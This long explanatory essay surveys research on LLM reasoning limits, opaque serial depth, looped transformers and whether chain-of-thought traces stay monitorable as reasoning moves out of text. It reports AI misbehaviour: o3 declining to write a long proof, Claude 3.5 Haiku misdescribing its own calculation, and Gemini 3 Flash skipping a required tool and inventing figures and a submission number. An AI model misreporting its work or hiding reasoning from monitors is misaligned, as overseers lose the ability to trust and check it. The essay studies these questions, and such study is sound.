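In April, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, using nine puzzles and six models, all older than GPT-5.5. Each model still began to fail at some level of difficulty, but that level varied by puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. But it failed Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved a Rubik's cube at the sixth level.

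Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, so they interpret the sudden drops as evidence of pattern matching, but the table above shows why that doesn't follow. The models' ranking also changed from puzzle to puzzle. This is better evidence because it suggests that each model had learned some puzzles better than others, rather than one skill that works for all nine.

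Some failures were also refusals. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 declined to write out a proof on the grounds that it would take several hundred lines. DeepSeek-R1 proved the same thing in 62 lines. This supports Lawsen's suggestion that models misjudge length, but the same test found a real gap in ability. Three models coped with the longer problems, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest.

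The results also go out of date quickly. According to *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models released before late 2024 solved almost none of its logic puzzles, and by March 2026 the best model solved 27% when asked directly. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning off.

None of this tests Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5 and later models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a recent model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but that is a different skill from writing a thousand moves without an error.

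### Shifted letters

Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what data their models were trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on letter puzzles. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who altered the numbers in traces.) One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace shows the result of the first.

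The researchers then changed the task, the length or the format:

- **Task.** Models learned three of the four possible pairs of operations and had to do the fourth. They always got the first step right, but only 0.01% of their final answers were correct.
- **Length.** Models that had trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tried to add or remove letters to make the length familiar.
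- **Format.** Deleting, replacing or inserting a token in the question reduced accuracy, and inserting a meaningless one did the most damage.

When the pair missing from training was "move, move", every training example that began with a move had continued with an alphabet shift. The models seem to have learned that sequence rather than two separate operations. In another test, models trained only on "shift, then move" had to move first and then shift. All their traces were wrong because they repeated the order from training, but all their answers were right because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order.

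Zhao and colleagues conclude that traces imitate the training data and that their apparent logic is a "mirage". They support this with a theorem, which in outline is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small term,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. The theorem limits how bad the error can be but doesn't say that it will be bad. If training uses only four-letter strings and the test only five-letter ones, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the largest error possible. A model with a perfectly general method would satisfy the theorem too.

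Goedecke objects that the experiment left out human language and used a model of about 600,000 parameters, which he considers far too small to reason. He also complains that the paper doesn't compare models with people, who often reason badly outside their own fields. The current version of the paper partly addresses his objection about size. The researchers found similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama and Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that they trained further on the puzzles.

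Training only on these puzzles still gives a network no evidence that "move" means the same thing whether it comes first or second. People know this from following many other instructions, and a large language model may have learned it the same way. But further training on a narrow set of puzzles could make the model stop applying what it had learned. The experiment shows that training on traces doesn't by itself produce a general method, but it doesn't rule out that varied training could.

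The paper's findings are hard to generalise to newer models. In one of its original examples, a Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. When The Decoder put the same question to GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, both answered correctly.

### Shortcuts in coloured grids

A model can solve a new problem using a rule that won't work on the next one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state their rules for puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual analogies. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to another grid. The designers built each puzzle around a simple idea,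 such as "inside" or "above".

The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. With code tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But in one puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right colour only because of the numbers arbitrarily assigned to the colours.

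About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw pictures and couldn't use the numbers that the models could. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. It's unlikely that all of those were shortcuts, but if they were, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. The models stated their rules as part of the answer, and more than 90% of the rules examined matched the grid that came with them, but the model didn't necessarily use the rule it stated.

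Scores could also understate models' abilities. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so it often identified the rule but failed to draw the result.

A better way to detect shortcuts is to test the same rule many times. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the downloadable models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model applied each rule either perfectly or not at all, the two figures would be about equal. If it had an independent 63% chance of success on every grid, it would get all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles. The real figure lies between 1% and 63%, so the model probably inferred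 some rules fully and many others only partly.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. There, puzzles fell into groups according to whether they involved recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The models had therefore learned some general categories, but these were based on actions rather than the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside".

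### New proofs

These studies are hard to reconcile with what AI systems did in mathematics in 2026. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's proof came with a version checked by Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this proof had also been checked by Lean. The unit distance proof in May was an earlier case.

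A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, but it could assemble one from known pieces. Mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques, and much of their skill lies in choosing ones that fit together so that every step is valid. Someone who thinks models only do approximate retrieval might still describe the model's proof that way. But if retrieval can produce a valid proof for a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades, it is unclear what reasoning would add.

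The refutation also separates two abilities that the Apple experiment compared, finding a method and executing it. 3-SAT is a restricted form of the satisfiability puzzles on which most of Utsho and colleagues' models failed at the third level. Those models were older, so the comparison isn't direct, but a system could plausibly discover a faster method for all such puzzles and still make mistakes when solving one by hand. Shojaee and colleagues assumed that executing a method is easier than finding it. That is true for a computer program, but not always for a mathematician, who may find a new theorem and still make mistakes in simple arithmetic.

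### Where answers can be checked

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong, so a company can reward a model for huge numbers of correct attempts in training. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval, combined with this kind of checking, would explain steady progress in mathematics and programming even if the models had no general method. He calls the limit on how far a model can follow steps its "inference horizon", and thinks the Apple study exposed it. Newer models have extended it, but unevenly.

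Reported successes are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because the same system's failures mostly go unreported. One correct proof shows that a system can reach a result of that kind, but not how often it would.

If Kambhampati is right, models should be weaker at open-ended tasks, such as judging whether a historian's explanation of a war is convincing or whether a company should enter a new market. No program can mark those answers, so models get poorer feedback in training. The same problem makes the weakness hard to measure. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on checking each step exactly, which may be impossible in less structured fields.

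Some reasoning habits might carry over from mathematics to other subjects. A model that has learned from proofs to look for counterexamples could also look for them when assessing a historian's claim. But this has to be shown separately, because the ability to prove theorems in geometry isn't evidence of good judgement about history.

### Separating a method from a stock of patterns

All three views are consistent with uneven performance. If models reason through the written steps, they should do much better with a trace than without one, and errors should accumulate as the trace gets longer. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), DeepSeek's non-reasoning V3.2 made errors on more than 85% of the hardest problems, while the error rates of reasoning versions stayed below 3.5%. If models retrieve patterns, they should do best on puzzles that are common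 online, which fits the results on Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. If the question can't be answered without specifying the system, scores should change with the format, as they did when o3 was given pictures instead of numbers.

A more decisive test would change only the rule. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses GSM8K+, a set of school maths problems that keeps the wording and format of a well-known test but redefines the arithmetic operators. The paper's measure of memorised test questions reached 70.8% for one small model on MATH, an ordinary benchmark, but was zero for every model on GSM8K+.

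Suppose the apple problem came with a note that "+" now means "multiply the two numbers and add 1". The first step still gives 3, but 3 + 6 is now 19. A model that relied on familiar solutions would tend to answer 9, whereas one that applied the new rule but sometimes slipped would give various wrong answers, such as 18 or 20. People would also sometimes answer 9 from habit, so the researcher should repeat the test with an invented symbol in place of "+".

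She should then vary the length of the problem separately. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) does this with arithmetic procedures in which the prompt states every step. It independently varies the number of steps and how far back the model must look for an earlier result, and it checks every intermediate value. Checking only the final answer would miss errors in the steps. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), 14.5% of correct answers followed incorrect intermediate steps.

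If accuracy fell as problems got longer but was about the same for familiar and invented rules, the model would probably have a general method that it sometimes carried out badly. If accuracy fell sharply on invented rules even when the problems were short, the model would more likely be relying on a stock of patterns. A model with a large enough stock might also handle invented rules as well as familiar ones, by combining its patterns to fit each new rule. If it could do this for any rule we invented, it would have a general method for the purposes of someone relying on its answers.

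## How architecture decides what must be written down

Two models could solve an unfamiliar problem by the same method and still write very different traces, because one can do more of the work between written tokens. An ordinary transformer has to write down part of any long enough chain of dependent steps, but designers can loosen that restriction. Some models released in 2026 run part of the network several times before producing each token, and researchers have built others that feed their internal numbers straight into the next step without choosing a word. To compare these designs, we need to measure how much each can compute before it must write something.

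### Counting dependent steps

A layer isn't a fixed amount of work, and in a new design it may be unclear what counts as one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind therefore measure depth using circuits from complexity theory rather than by counting layers. They break a network's calculation into small operations that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transform a single number. The depth is again the number of operations on the longest route from input to output.

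Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
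3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight units in each hidden layer, it would be only 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds instead of two. A third hidden layer of four units would add 4. Making a network wider therefore adds little depth compared with adding layers.

Several circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

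Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C.

It excludes circuits vastly larger than the network, since a giant table listing the right output for every possible input could be shallower than the network without doing any reasoning. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably impossible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a circuit they can construct, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

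In a language model, certain points in the calculation are treated as readable, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest route from one readable point to the next. Generating a trace of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes through the model, but the count starts again at every token, so an ordinary transformer's opaque depth is the depth of a single pass.

By hand, they calculated bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. For the largest, the bound is

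11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, or 2¹⁷, the second part adds only 340. The group also released a program that does the calculation in seconds. It overestimates the depth by about 28%, but working out a new design by hand can take hours.

The steps in Gemma's bound of 11,662 are single additions and multiplications, and one sum over a few thousand numbers uses about a dozen of them. The bound therefore doesn't imply that Gemma can follow an argument of that many steps without writing. It is also only an upper limit. Qwen3-32B presumably has a depth in the thousands too, yet without its trace it almost always failed to combine even four rotations in He and colleagues' puzzle.

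### How depth grows with the design

The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token, T is the number of tokens, and C is the number of latent reasoning steps. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Design | What can carry unwritten results forward | How depth grows |
|---|---|---|
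| Ordinary transformer | The layers of a single pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A running state that each token updates | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The network's final numbers, fed back in place of a word | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory | Stored numbers that outlast one query | No limit in terms of L, T, C and D |

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary stored as numbers. Each update depends on the one before, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain of 100,000 updates with no readable intermediate steps.

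Continuous latent reasoning works like a trace without words. In COCONUT, a method Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer directly back in as its next input. In the five-cups example, such a model could keep the current order in those numbers, update it once per latent step for any number of swaps, and write only the final order. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that somebody might find a way to read these states as words, but for their figure they assume that nobody can.

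A memory has the same effect over a longer period. If the model reads stored numbers, computes with them and stores the result, the next query can start where the last one stopped. Notes stored as ordinary text add no depth, because they are readable.

A text diffusion model drafts all the tokens at once and then revises the whole draft several times. If each draft counts as readable, the depth is again one pass. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable draft isn't an explanation. An ordinary trace often sets out an argument in order because the model learned from people who wrote that way, but a series of half-finished drafts may not follow the order of an argument.

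They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their program calculated its depth as 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower, but part of the gap must come from their test model having fewer layers (28, compared with Gemma's 48).

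### Deciding which points are readable

All of these results depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no formal definition. They suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text at that point. The other is whether training pushed the text towards imitating human writing, without strong pressure towards anything else. Reinforcement learning on hard problems applies such other pressure, so a token could count as readable early in a model's development and become doubtful later.

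Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a rule that someone could apply before a model is trained. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, treat a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model started out, after pre-training, producing material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
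- It can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with a meaning that people have assigned.
- Its developers haven't altered it to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

COCONUT fails the second condition because it outputs arbitrary lists of numbers. A method that feeds back a blend of several likely words also fails it. The passages of a natural language autoencoder are in English, but they fail the third condition if training has strongly optimised them to encode activations.

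Ordinary reinforcement learning never breaks the rule, even if it garbles the trace. If training produced a private code like the one with "violin" and "harbour", those tokens would still count as readable, and the measured depth wouldn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately, because judging whether a trace is still legible requires testing the finished model, while their rule can be applied using only the design, the training plan and the way the company intends to run the model. As a result, "readable" refers to where the tokens came from, and what the model now writes may not be legible.

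### Working out a depth

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (D in the table above), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of products in pairs.

For a model with 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The 13 and 17 are the exponents in 8,192 = 2¹³ and 131,072 = 2¹⁷.

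| System | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 layers runs once per token | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| 30 of the layers run three times | (30 + 90) × 86 | 10,320 |
| The 60-layer model takes 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

The first figure would still be 4,140 for a text of one token, so document length barely affects it. Running half of the layers three times doubles the depth. Letting the model take a thousand steps without producing words multiplies the depth by a thousand, and a thousand steps would be a short trace by current standards.

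These figures can't be compared with Google DeepMind's because Sheffield and colleagues count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, which generally gives lower totals. They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public, calculated the same way.

Sheffield and colleagues found no publicly downloadable model that writes ordinary traces and has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly over recent years, and developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write longer traces. Two recent models have unusually high depth for their number of layers. One, Kimi-K3, uses a component that keeps a running state, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. They attribute the high depth of the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to their own definition, which counts a long series of very small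 calculations that probably don't amount to much reasoning.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs each token through some of its layers more than once before predicting the next one. Sebastian Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026. The output of its 22nd and last layer goes back to the first and passes through all 22 again, so each token gets 44 layers of processing. The model needs roughly half as much memory for its layers as a 44-layer model, but about as much computation.

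The idea of repeating layers dates from 2018. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied it to a much larger model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users can choose 8, 32 or 64. According to Raschka, results on a common-sense test stopped improving after about eight loops, while results in school mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

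Newer models use far fewer. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, runs 12 of its 24 layers three times (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026).

| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers applied to each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 8, of which 4 repeat | up to 64 | up to 260 |
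| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24, of which 12 repeat | 3 | 48 |

Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved results slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation, and that more loops made training less stable. A modest amount of looping seems worthwhile. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, memory and number of parameters. It estimated that running the middle half of the layers twice would reach the same quality with 7% to 18% less training computation. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to use looping, whether or not they want shorter traces.

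The cups example shows why a few extra loops could matter. In theory, a network that could combine neighbouring swaps for ten rounds in one pass, instead of five, could follow 1,024 swaps instead of 32. Trained networks gain less. In He and colleagues' small transformers, each doubling of depth multiplied the length they could follow without a trace by a little under four. Those transformers had separate layers, and repeating the same layers may help less.

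Looping gives a model more computation but no extra parameters for storing facts. In experiments that Raschka summarises, it hardly changed how much a model could memorise, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics.

### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. On 5 September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin 2026, The Next Web) reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to disclose such changes. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI itself relied on reading Astra's traces for much of its case that the model was well behaved.

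Pachocki replied that he wanted to stop a race set off by "confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that traces were becoming less useful for monitoring for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but notes that Pachocki's statement about depth would also be true of a model that had more layers instead.

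Pachocki's answer treats depth as what matters, and there is a good argument for this. A model that runs 60 layers twice has the same depth as one with 120 separate layers, so both must write a token after the same number of steps. The looped model is, if anything, more restricted, because its second pass has to repeat the operations of the first. Anyone who accepts the 120-layer model has no obvious reason to object to the looped one.

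It is harder to say how reassuring the figure is. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders know the ratio but not the depth. If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,160, as in the 60-layer example, Astra could have a depth of up to 10,320, far below the 5.2 million of a model taking a thousand latent steps. But a change in behaviour should be judged against the models Astra replaced, which Sheffield and colleagues think may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

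In the system card for Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, mostly because they are shorter and less informative. Raschka doubts that looping is the cause. He compares Astra to a well-prepared student who needs less scrap paper in an exam, and notes that the small GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet nobody worries that Sol is hiding something. This comparison shows that shorter traces are not new, but it doesn't show that they are equally informative, because a student who uses less scrap paper also shows less of her working. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think that greater depth could have contributed significantly.

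Some researchers worry more about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training a new one, while a looped model may only need more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, which is faster and less expensive. In Huginn, the user sets the number of loops. A company under pressure from competitors could quickly raise its model's loop count, and outsiders wouldn't be able to tell.

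Adding more loops would make sense only if they helped. Each one slows the generation of every token, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two. Loop counts have fallen since Huginn, but nobody has published results on many loops in a model of Astra's size.

### When loops share stored data

The calculation so far assumes that information from a late loop can reach an early one only through a written token. Whether this is true depends on how the model stores data about earlier tokens.

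When a transformer processes a token, each layer saves some numbers about it, which the same layer uses when processing later tokens. In most looped models, a layer saves a separate set of numbers on each loop. The first loop for a new token uses what the first loops saved for earlier tokens, the second loop uses what the second loops saved, and so on. Nothing passes from the end of one token's processing to the beginning of the next.

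Keeping a separate set of saved numbers for each loop takes a lot of memory, so a designer might let loops share sets. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five sets, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one saved. On the next token, the first loop reads the numbers that the sixth loop saved for the previous token. The model can continue from there, and the sixth loop can then pass a more advanced result to the token after that. Each token can extend the chain by about five loops, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, even though each token went through only ten.

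The depth then grows with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network, even if the number of loops per token is limited. The model still has to write tokens, but their content wouldn't need to carry the intermediate results. Even a row of dots could support serial computation, which it can't do in an ordinary transformer.

Geiping and colleagues describe sharing of this kind and acknowledge that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. However, a model may not learn to use that extra depth during training. Nanbeige's developers tried having both loops share one set of stored numbers, which halved the memory needed, but the model did worse and they released the version with separate sets.

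In his statement, Pachocki didn't explain how Astra stores its data or whether the depth he meant was for one token or a whole reply. There is no public evidence that Astra shares data between loops. But a company that wants its depth figure to reassure outsiders needs to state how the model stores data and which of the two depths the figure measures.

### Better prediction and unwritten work

Unlike depth, which is part of a model's design, no-CoT capability is a property of the trained network. It is what the model can solve when it must answer without a trace, and researchers can measure it directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pre-training and architecture affect this capability. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes increased it.

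Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives the i-th token of a text the probability pᵢ, and the text has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

It makes sense that better prediction would reduce the need for written steps, because people often write down results without their working. To predict the last number in "seven tickets at £13 each came to £91", a model has to multiply within a single pass. Pre-training on billions of such sentences rewards a network for doing unwritten calculations, and the lower its perplexity, the more of them it has probably learned. This would bring the network closer to the limit set by its depth without raising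 that limit.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control what appears in their traces. This control increased with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI describes both of its measurements as imperfect, but concludes from them that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, the networks as they are after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

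If the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability holds, those dates suggest that for three years OpenAI's models improved mainly at what they could do with a trace, and that since GPT-5.3 they have also improved without one. That would fit Pachocki's remark that the trend didn't depend on architecture. Astra is also hard to interpret because its pre-training and possibly its design changed at about the same time.

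The record itself may be unreliable, partly because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

In a LessWrong post of 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with how capable the finished models built on it are without a chain of thought. Draganover argues that architectural changes can increase this capability further, and calls on all the leading companies to publish how the two measures are related in their own models.

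The correlation is useful for forecasting but doesn't show the cause, because models with lower perplexity tend to be newer and larger, and may have more layers or better data. To measure the effect of depth, a researcher would want to change only the depth.

### One network with different numbers of loops

A looped model allows that experiment, because the same weights can run once, twice or ten times. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports such tests on a research version of the model, trained with varying numbers of loops.

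The company measured the model's no-CoT time horizon, meaning its time horizon without a written reasoning trace. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, usually with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model's horizon was 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers and 37 seconds with three. If the research version repeats half of its layers, as Inkling 2 Mini does, going from one pass to three doubled its depth and slightly more than doubled its horizon.

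On a test of serial reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training. This directly supports the worry that somebody could run a finished model with more loops. More loops also improved its scores on tests of finding information in long texts, but not on four tests of factual knowledge, as one would expect if looping adds working time and not storage.

Thinking Machines also reports that the model's traces became shorter as the loops increased but "stayed legible throughout". The shortening is as expected from the argument about depth, since a model that can do more in each pass needs fewer written steps. The legibility gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' expectation that words keep their normal meanings by default. But a legible trace can still leave things out. If a trace shrinks from twelve lines to eight, the reader loses whatever was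 in the other four, even though the remaining eight may be perfectly clear.

A looped model can still write more than an ordinary one. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, found that Inkling 2 Mini needed about 152,000 tokens per task to reach the same score that Qwen3.8 27B reached with about 110,000. Qwen is an ordinary transformer, but it uses five times as many parameters for each token, which also lets it do more in each pass. Thinking Machines' claim that looping saves tokens is based on a comparison with the same network running fewer loops. A model's architecture or token count alone isn't enough to work out how much it leaves unwritten.

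The 37-second horizon is also short, enough for mental arithmetic or a simple puzzle, and the model still writes long traces for anything harder. A much larger network might gain more or less from each loop. So far, only the developer has published these tests.

### Reading the state between loops

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition leaves open whether someone could read the numbers that pass from one loop to the next. If so, those numbers would be readable points and the opaque depth would be lower.

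The intermediate states of looped models may be easier to read than those of ordinary ones. Huginn was trained to stop after a varying number of loops, so its final layers must be able to turn the state after almost any loop into a sensible next token. One of its stopping rules relies on this: the software computes the next-token probabilities after each loop and stops when they have hardly changed from the loop before. The middle layers of an ordinary transformer don't have to produce states that the final layers can decode, and reading them takes a separate tool.

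Researchers who decoded Huginn's states got meaningful words from the intermediate loops. One user of Ouro, which can also stop early, compared the tokens it would have written after each loop and found that they were identical in more than 95% of cases. In the remaining cases the extra loops changed the token, though many of the changes affected only the phrasing.

One decoded token per loop shows much less than a written trace. It can reveal that the model changed "yes" to "no" on its third loop, but not why. The model also doesn't need the decoded word. When it tracks the cups in writing, its next pass reads the written "ECADB". The next loop instead reads the full list of numbers, and a word decoded from that list could miss the part that matters. Inkling 2 Mini always runs three loops, so its developers had less reason to make the earlier states readable.

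### Why a shallow model can still leave things out

Opaque serial depth can show that some work must pass through the text, which fits METR's finding that models wrote out the steps needed to use difficult clues. As models become deeper or better trained, they will be able to use more clues without writing out the steps, and findings like METR's will apply to fewer problems.

But the limit applies only to long computations. Even a shallow model can pick up the Stanford professor's opinion in one pass, and Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only one pass to do the sum it then misdescribed. No plausible reduction in depth would have prevented either failure. Depth also can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints far more often than V3. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base network, so the two have the same opaque serial depth.

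Conversely, a looped or latent model could do most of its work without words and then write an accurate summary of what influenced its answer, as the doctor did with her note about the rash. The summary would be harder to check because less of the work would depend on it. A developer who wants traces that mention the professor will have to train for that directly, since a model too shallow to track five cups without writing can still reach its answer without mentioning him.

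## What tools, retrieval and checkers contribute

Tools move work outside the network, unlike looping, which moves it from the written trace into the network. A model that can run a program, search a library or send a proof to a checker may write little of the working itself. But the surrounding software can record the model's requests and the results, and for some questions that record is better evidence than a trace.

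### One puzzle, three systems

Suppose a user asks for the fewest moves needed to solve Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. The answer is 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023.

A model with a code interpreter, which is software that runs programs, can write a short program to count the moves. The harness sends the program to the interpreter and adds the output, 1,023, to the text. The model then reads this output and writes its answer.

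With retrieval, the model writes a search query instead. A search engine returns several passages, one of which gives the formula 2ⁿ − 1. The model substitutes 10 for n, gets 1,023 and cites the passage.

The model uses a formal language to write a proof that ten discs need exactly 1,023 moves, and a program called a proof checker checks it line by line. If the checker returns an error message, the model revises the proof until the checker accepts it.

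| | Code interpreter | Retrieval | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the approach | The model | The model | The model |
| Where 1,023 comes from | The interpreter | The passage's formula and the model's arithmetic, or the model's memory | The model |
| What the record establishes | This program gave this output | The model had this passage in front of it | The proof establishes the statement as written |
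| What it leaves open | Why the model wrote that program, and whether it used the output | Whether the model used the passage | How the model found the proof |

Each system changes the trace differently. The interpreter removes the intermediate counts, though anyone can rerun the program to see them. Retrieval adds pages of text that may not have affected the answer. A checker fills the trace with failed attempts and error messages that don't appear in the accepted proof.

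### What a log of tool calls can show

If the harness has logged a tool call, the call happened. A model's own account of its calls is much weaker evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which Gemini 3 Flash had to use a verification tool before continuing. The log contained no tool calls, and the model invented quantities of bottled water and medical kits and gave a submission number that didn't exist. Someone who read only the reply would have had no reason to doubt it.

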